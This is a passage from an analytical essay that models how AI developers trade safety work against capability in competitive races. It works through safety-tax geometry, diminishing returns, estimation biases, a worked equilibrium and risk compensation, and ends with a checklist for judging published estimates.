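ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²).

Suppose α = 60° and B = 1. A developer who puts the whole budget into capability gains 1 unit of capability and half a unit of safety, because the two directions partly align. That developer can get more safety only by turning away from the capability direction.

| Capability gain ΔC | Safety gain ΔS | Average: ΔC per unit of safety | Capability lost per further unit of safety |
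|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2.73 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | grows without limit |

The last column gives the capability lost per unit of safety for a very small further gain in safety. When safety reaches its maximum of 1, the model is still half a unit more capable than at the start, so the average is positive. But the last tiny gains in safety reduce capability by far more than they raise safety.

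Each added unit of safety gives up more capability than the last only because the developer is dividing a fixed budget. If the developer trained only for safety and B kept growing, each unit of safety would add half a unit of capability, with no diminishing returns. Young's curve therefore shows the capability given up by training for safety instead. The safest version has 0.5 units more capability than the original model and 0.5 units less than a version trained only for capability.

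Young also proposes a tax rate that researchers could estimate by examining a model before any safety training. With one capability, the rate is cos² α, the square of the overlap between the two directions. This rate correctly gives the most safety a developer can gain with capability unchanged, B√(1 − cos² α). But squaring removes the sign of cos α, so the tax rate alone can't distinguish safety work that helps capability from safety work that hurts it. For example, the rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, even though safety training that uses the whole budget raises capability by 0.5 at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°. A race model needs cos α itself, which is +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

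The missing sign weakens Young's explanation of the large reasoning losses that Huang and colleagues found. Young attributes them to a high tax rate for reasoning, but a high rate would fit a large improvement equally well. The description of α = 0, where safety and capability point the same way, has a similar problem. Young writes that each unit of safety then loses a unit of capability. By the equation above, ΔS = ΔC, so each unit of safety brings a unit of capability, and the one-to-one loss occurs at α = 180°.

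Young's account of how the tax changes with model size could help with extrapolation. Some overlap between safety and a capability may come from the subject itself, since legitimate and dangerous chemistry draw on the same knowledge. Other overlap is accidental, because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. If accidental overlaps are random, they add about m′/d to the tax rate, where m′ is the number of unrelated capabilities and d the number of dimensions, so doubling d halves their contribution. Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size to see which losses shrink and which remain. It would also help to plot the signed slope, because random overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so accidental effects should help some capabilities and hurt others.

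The theory holds only for small changes near the starting model, because larger changes may rotate the directions. It also assumes the safety direction is known, though choosing the right one may be the harder problem. For now, the equation is more useful for showing how a positive average can hide a steep marginal loss than for estimating that loss.

### Diminishing returns in safety

Later units of safety work may also bring less safety. Gan models this with a learning multiplier, the speed at which a laboratory gains safety knowledge compared with its speed at a baseline share of compute. If s is the share of compute used for safety research and s₀ is the baseline share, the multiplier is

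y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5√(s/s₀).

Half of the baseline learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying the models the laboratory has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. In Gan's baseline, s₀ is 5 percent. The last column of the table shows how long the laboratory would take to halve the danger from a model of a given capability, calculated from Gan's assumed baseline rate of learning.

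| Safety share | Multiple of baseline share | Speed of learning | Months to halve the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 45% | 9 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 20 | 2.74 | 2.9 |

A laboratory needs four times the baseline share to learn one and a half times as fast, and nine times the share to learn twice as fast. At a share of 20 percent, average learning per unit of compute is three times the marginal gain, so an analyst who used the average to estimate the gain from a further increase would overestimate it by a factor of three.

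These numbers are assumptions. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger. Experiments with training data give mixed evidence on a narrower form of diminishing returns. *DataRx* (2026) describes adding safety examples while training models on school mathematics. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the models learned a narrow set of risks too closely. With another dataset, safety got worse as the share of safety data rose. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Llama's share of safe answers rose by 4.7 percentage points in the first step and 10.5 in the last.

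In the earlier condition for a developer's choice, k is the amount by which one more unit of safety work raises the chance of a safe outcome. Diminishing returns in safety mean that k falls as x rises. Suppose the next unit still lowers capability by 4 points, so the slope of C hasn't changed, but k has halved. The developer now gives up twice as much capability for each percentage point of safety. A dose experiment therefore has to measure both safety and capability. The curve fitted to safety should also be free to change direction, which a square root can't do.

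### Three biases in evidence from past safety work

Without a dose experiment, an analyst may try to infer the slope from measures that developers have already adopted. This can mislead because developers tend to start with the least burdensome measures. Suppose six independent measures change capability by +7, +5, +3, +1, −1 and −3 points. A developer interested only in capability would adopt the first four and gain 16 points, an average of 4 per measure, but the next measure would reduce capability by 1 point.

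Adding the six measures in this order gives totals of 7, 12, 15, 16, 15 and 12 points, matching the curve 8x − x² at whole units. No single measure has diminishing returns here, and the curve bends only because of the order the developer chose. A regulator who required the measures that prevent the most harm first might produce a very different curve from the same six. This also means the slope for one measure isn't always the slope a race model needs. If more refusal training has become expensive but the developer could add a cheap filter instead, the return to the next unit depends on the filter.

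New methods cause another error by shifting the whole curve. Suppose a developer did six units of safety work under the old curve, 8x − x², and had 12 points. Better techniques then change the curve to 10x − x², and the developer increases its work to seven units and has 21 points. The slope of the curve is −4 at both observations, but a line drawn between them has a slope of 9, which wrongly credits the gain to the extra unit of work. The gain came from the better techniques, and the developer would have had 24 points if it had stayed at six units.

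Such shifts happen. Mou and colleagues' small add-on preserved general abilities much better than retraining all the weights. Zhang and colleagues replaced fixed refusals with answers that addressed the particular request, which made safety training more effective and longer lasting without reducing helpfulness. To avoid mistaking better methods for a return to effort, an analyst should compare doses of the same method, or hold the dose fixed and compare methods.

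The share of a joint effect credited to each cause can also depend on the order in which an analyst adds or removes the causes. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when three laboratories race and 6 percent when they coordinate. Two forces cause this difference of 69 percentage points. The laboratories compete for a prize that rewards speed, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. If Gan removes the competition first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, so competition accounts for 63 points, or 91 percent of the difference. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the competition then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. Competition's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

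The same ambiguity arises with safeguards. Suppose that a model scores 100 points without safeguards, 97 with refusal training, 98 with a filter and 97 with both, because the filter blocks only requests that the trained model already refuses. The filter lowers the score by 2 points if it is added first and by nothing if it is added after refusal training. A company dividing the total loss between two teams might reasonably assign the filter the average of 1 point. But for a developer who already has refusal training and is deciding whether to keep the filter, its marginal effect is zero. An analyst estimating a slope should therefore start from the safeguards the developer has now and change one of them.

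### Testing for an interaction

Order matters in these examples because the effects aren't independent. The same idea provides a test for the interaction effect. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used this kind of complementarity in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) to explain why firms adopt some practices together. Applied to safety work and capability spending, the test needs a score for each of four combinations:

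interaction = (score with both − score with safety work only) − (score with extra spending only − score with neither).

For the earlier example of a system that catches faulty training runs, this gives (104 − 47) − (100 − 50), or +7. The same formula applied to Gan's four risk figures gives 75 − 33 − 12 + 6, or 36. This is the difference between the 63 points and the 27 points credited to competition in the two orders. If the interaction were zero, the order would make no difference.

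The test needs precise data because the errors in all four scores add up. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2. A true interaction of 7 points would be clear, but one of 3 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

The sign of the interaction can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose extra compute raises performance from 50 to 100 without a safeguard and from 40 to 88 with it. The safeguard reduces the gain from 50 points to 48, which is a negative interaction, but increases the percentage gain from 100% to 120%, which is a positive one. Points are the right unit for a model that adds C(x) to performance, and percent is the right unit for a constant-elasticity model like that of Jensen and colleagues.

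Comparing different companies is a poor substitute for running all four combinations. As Susan Athey and Scott Stern explained in a 1998 paper on testing for complementarity in organisations, firms choose their own practices, often for reasons that researchers can't observe and that may also affect performance. A well-managed laboratory might have both strong safety work and productive researchers even if neither helps the other. A laboratory that trains all four versions itself avoids this problem.

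The closest evidence so far is Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF lowered test scores for small models and preserved or raised them for large ones. This suggests that safety training and model size interact positively, at least for their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness training. But they compared models that had all of this training with models that had none, so the interaction could be positive for the first units of safety work and negative for later ones, just as the own effect can change sign. To find the interaction at a product's current level of safety work, a researcher would have to train a small and a large model with slightly less and slightly more than that level, and compare the two slopes.

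## Putting the estimate into a race model and checking it

A dose experiment estimates one developer's capability curve. To predict how much safety work competing developers will choose, an analyst also has to specify how capability affects a developer's chance of winning the race and how safety work reduces the risk of disaster. The numbers in the case below are hypothetical.

### From test scores to a payoff

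Suppose a developer trains versions of a model with two, four, six and eight units of safety work. After the analyst subtracts 6 points per unit for the capability work given up, as before, the gains lie exactly on the curve C(x) = 8x − x². Real scores would scatter around the curve.

Two equal developers now compete. Each has performance proportional to e^(0.05 · C(x)) and wins with a probability equal to its share of total performance. Only the gap in capability points matters, so a developer who is 10 points ahead always has a 62 percent chance of winning. Gan uses the same kind of contest with arrival dates in place of capability points, and chooses a sensitivity at which a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The sensitivity here, 0.05, would have to come from evidence about what decides the race, because a benchmark can't supply it.

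A win is safe with probability x/(1 + x), which is 80 percent at four units and 90 percent at nine. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if its system is safe, and nobody receives anything otherwise. If q is the chance of winning, a developer's expected payoff is therefore

q · x/(1 + x).

### Solving for the equilibrium

In equilibrium, neither developer can do better by changing its own safety work while its rival's stays the same. A little more safety work raises the chance that a win is safe, in proportion to its current level, at a rate of 1/(x(1 + x)) per unit. It also changes the chance of winning at a proportional rate of (1 − q) · 0.05 · C′(x). Since the developers are equal, q is 1/2, and since C′(x) is 8 − 2x, this second rate is −0.05(x − 4). The two effects cancel when

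0.05(x − 4) = 1/(x(1 + x)).

Above four units, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet only once, at x ≈ 4.74. At that point, each developer has about 15.5 of the 16 capability points it could have had, and the chance of disaster is 17.4 percent.

Most race models are too complicated to solve this way. Jensen and colleagues solve theirs by guessing a strategy for each developer, calculating each one's best reply to the others, and repeating until the strategies stop changing. They note that this usually works but that the strategies may never settle. In the worked case each developer has a single best reply and the game has a single equilibrium, so an analyst could use that case to test a program that runs this method.

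At 4.74 units, the average return is +3.3 points per unit and the marginal return is −1.5. Safety work as a whole made each developer much more capable, although the last bit made it slightly less capable. In this model, any developer that chooses its best level of safety work loses some capability on the last unit. So if a well-run company complains that its newest safeguard slows it down, that isn't evidence that its earlier safety work did.

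As before, a developer does the first four units out of self-interest alone. How far it goes beyond four depends on the tax on later units and on how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. The last column of the table shows what an analyst would predict by assuming that every unit has the marginal return found at 4.74 units.

| Sensitivity | Safety work x | Average return | Marginal return | Chance of disaster | Prediction from a constant −1.5 |
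|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.22 | +1.8 | −4.4 | 13.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.74 | +3.3 | −1.5 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 0.10 | 4.42 | +3.6 | −0.8 | 18.5% | 23.7% |
| 0.50 | 4.10 | +3.9 | −0.2 | 19.6% | 45.0% |

Doubling the sensitivity from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers safety work from 4.74 to 4.42 units. *Information Hazards in AI Races* likewise finds, in its model, that races where small leads matter more are at least as dangerous under most parameter values. But here, however high the sensitivity, developers still do at least four units of safety work and the chance of disaster stays below 20 percent. Adding competitors also lowers safety work. With a very large number of equal developers and a sensitivity of 0.05, each would again choose 4.42 units.

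The constant of −1.5 has no floor, so it greatly overstates the danger of a very decisive race. Using the average return of +3.3 as the constant is even worse, because the model then predicts unlimited voluntary safety.

### Which assumptions matter most

The prediction depends above all on C(x) being net of other uses of the resources. An analyst who forgot to subtract the capability work given up would use 14x − x², which peaks at seven units. That omission alone would lead the model to predict 7.33 units of safety work and a 12 percent chance of disaster, which is far too optimistic.

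The position of the peak also matters a good deal. Developers would choose 4.36 units if the curve were 7x − x², which peaks at 3.5, and 5.14 units if it were 9x − x², which peaks at 4.5. Doubling the contest sensitivity would have a smaller effect, so measuring the doses around the peak is more useful here than refining that sensitivity.

The form of the contest can matter as much as the data. If performance were 100 + C(x), a developer with 115 points would beat one with 105 only 52 percent of the time. Because a small lead would add so little to the chance of winning, both developers would choose about 6.4 units. An analyst should run both versions unless there is evidence about how often a lead of a given size wins.

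We can't infer the sensitivity from the amount of safety work alone, because that amount also depends on how concerned developers are about disaster. Suppose a developer's loss from a disaster is d times the value of the prize. The right side of the equilibrium condition is then multiplied by 1 + d. At a sensitivity of 0.05, a developer with d = 1 chooses 5.23 units of safety work, compared with 4.74 when d = 0. At a sensitivity of 0.10, the developer with d = 1 chooses 4.74. Observing 4.74 units therefore can't distinguish careless developers in a mild race from more careful ones in a fierce race. Gan has a similar problem. The share of compute that racing laboratories put into research determines only the product of the contest's sensitivity and the prize's share of total value, so Gan has to assume one to find the other.

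Observed behaviour can still show that a model is wrong. In the worked case, no positive sensitivity makes a developer choose three units. If a developer did choose three, the analyst would have to recheck the curve, the count of safety effort or the assumption that developers know their own interests. Gan's calibration fails in a similar way when the period of rapid AI progress lasts less than about 13 months, because then no contest sensitivity makes the assumed research share an equilibrium.

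A few other assumptions affect the result less visibly:

- Only the winner can cause a disaster. If either developer could cause one, both would still choose 4.74 units as long as d = 0, but the chance of disaster would rise from 17 to 32 percent.
- Capability adds no danger of its own, so theta is zero. If theta were 1, developers would choose about 5.7 units, because losing some capability would itself make a system safer.
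- The prize doesn't grow with capability. Jensen and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that one of their results about subsidies depends on it.
- Developers weigh safety against usefulness consistently. Redwood Research considers this a good model of some decisions and a poor one of others, since the loss of usefulness may account for less than half of whether a safety measure is politically feasible.

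### A laggard and a common rule

Suppose one developer has done one unit of safety work and its rival has done 4.74. The laggard has 7 capability points and the rival has 15.5. The laggard wins 40 percent of the time, and only half of its wins are safe. A second unit of safety work adds 5 capability points, which raises its chance of winning to 46 percent, and it raises the chance that a win is safe to 67 percent. The overall chance of disaster falls from 30 to 25 percent, so this laggard should catch up by doing more safety work.

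*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* attributes participants' unsafe choices to a mixture of early momentum, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind. Participants could only catch up by taking unsafe steps, which moved them further than safe ones. An analyst shouldn't apply the paper's finding to a developer on the rising part of the curve, who would fall further behind by skipping safety work.

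The finding fits better if a developer is behind for some other reason, such as owning less compute. If this gives it 20 fewer capability points, in equilibrium it does 4.55 units of safety work and the leader does 5.14. The laggard is more likely to lose, so each extra capability point raises its chance of winning by a larger proportion, and it gives up fewer points for safety. However far behind it is, it never does fewer than four units.

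A rule that binds both developers has a different effect from restraint by one. Suppose the rule requires six units from each. Both drop to 12 capability points, their odds of winning stay even, and the chance of disaster falls from 17.4 to 14.3 percent. Each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.413 to 0.429, so both would vote for the rule.

Neither developer would keep to the rule without enforcement. A developer that secretly cut its safety work to about 4.8 units would win 54 percent of the time and raise its payoff to 0.449. If only one developer does six units and the other chooses freely, the chance of disaster falls to 15.9 percent, which is just under half the improvement from binding both. In Gan's three-laboratory model, restraint by one laboratory yields a smaller share of the improvement. When one slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut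 research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement from a common rule.

The worked case may make the rule look better than it is. Because the prize is fixed, developers lose nothing when both become less capable, so they would always vote for a stricter rule. In practice, their customers would notice the 3.5-point loss in capability. The rule is also less attractive if it leaves a developer out. If a third, otherwise equal developer were not bound by it, that developer would win 37 percent of the time instead of 33 percent.

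### When better safety methods encourage more risk

So far the safety methods have stayed the same. If researchers discover a better method and share it with everyone, developers may respond by taking more risk. This is called risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because the car is safer.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore the problem in a competition between AI developers. Each developer has a trade-off curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but also lets companies build more capable systems that they would previously have considered too dangerous. Competition encourages companies to build these systems because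 a more capable system is more likely to win, and the added risk can cancel the breakthrough's entire benefit.

Compensation stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary can't turn better safety into more performance, so further safety improvements reduce risk. Companies with little concern for safety may already be at the boundary, so even a small improvement makes them safer. More cautious companies are further from it and have room to take more risk, so their safety may not improve until alignment costs have fallen far enough to bring them to the boundary.

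In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the contest would have to take a particular form. The boundary may not be fixed, and if the breakthrough also helps researchers find new ways to raise performance, some compensation will continue.

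None of this requires competition. The essay *notes on risk compensation* describes a single developer that chooses a capability level K after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of survival is e^(−K/S), and the developer values survival at K + v, where v is the value of life without the system compared with a catastrophe. Its best choice is K = S − v, or zero if S is less than v. The table uses v = 2 and caps capability at 8, both chosen for illustration.

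| Safety work S | Capability chosen K | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 45% |
| 20 | 8 | 67% |
| 40 | 8 | 82% |

At first, better safety makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the developer to build something it otherwise wouldn't have. Once capability reaches its limit, more safety work can only reduce the risk. The essay compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were in wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from flying recklessly.

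The peak of C(x) works much like a performance boundary in the worked case. Suppose a new method doubles the odds that a win is safe at every x. If developers still did 4.74 units of safety work, the chance of disaster would fall from 17.4 to 9.5 percent. Instead they cut back to 4.45 units, and it falls to 10.1 percent. This undoes only about 7 percent of the improvement, because cutting safety work below four units would make developers less capable. An analyst who had entered the marginal return of −1.5 as a constant would predict a cut to 3.44 units, which would undo 40 percent of the improvement.

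Seven percent is probably too low for a real race. In the worked case, developers can respond only by cutting their own safety work, which the essay calls crowding out. Real developers can also release a more capable system. *International Races for Risky Technologies* includes a similar choice between the most capable version a competitor knows how to build and a weaker version it understands better.

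In Gan's model, laboratories can respond to more productive safety research by putting more compute into capability research. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the laboratories don't react, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. If they do react, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across Gan's simulations, this reaction offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. These figures come from assumed parameters, but they show that laboratories can offset a substantial part of the benefit without cancelling it.

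Whether risk compensation matters today depends on how much developers are holding back. *notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may already have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models. A commenter on the essay replies that developers are holding back very little, so they have almost no restraint to relax. According to the essay, this is largely true now but is likely to change when systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that safety concerns now limit at least some releases.

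Better safety can also make developers slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evenly matched firms pause if they are slightly above the rising safety threshold and race if they are far above it. Faster safety progress favours pausing, presumably because the threshold reaches their level sooner and firms lose less by pausing. An analyst should therefore find out whether a safety advance makes greater capability acceptable now or shortens the wait until it is safe, because the two can have opposite effects on speed.

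### Checks for a published estimate

An analyst can use the following table to decide whether a published figure is ready for a race model. A study with a problem in one row may still be useful, but its figure may measure something other than what the model needs.

| Check | What the analyst needs | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | A statement of what affects what, such as a developer's safety effort affecting its own capability | The study reports "complementarity" without saying which kind, or someone uses a before-and-after score as theta |
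| Baseline | The exact comparison model, and whether the figure subtracts the capability work given up | A comparison with the raw model supports a claim about the newest safeguard |
| Unit | Effort in compute, labour, examples or time, with dual-purpose work counted the same way in cost and gain | The study counts safeguards as if they were equal, or uses reward as a measure of effort |
| Benchmarks | Separate scores on tests that resemble what decides the race, all with the same harness | The study gives only an average with unexplained weights, or uses tests that models have nearly mastered |
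| Dose range | At least four doses of one measure, with the current dose inside the range | The study has only two points, or its "doses" are different measures that the developer adopted cheapest first |
| Slope or average | The change in capability from a little more effort at the current dose | Someone divides a total gain by total effort and enters the result as a constant |
| Uncertainty | A range that includes differences between training runs, and the equilibria at both ends of it | The study relies on one training run, or claims a definite sign when the range includes zero |
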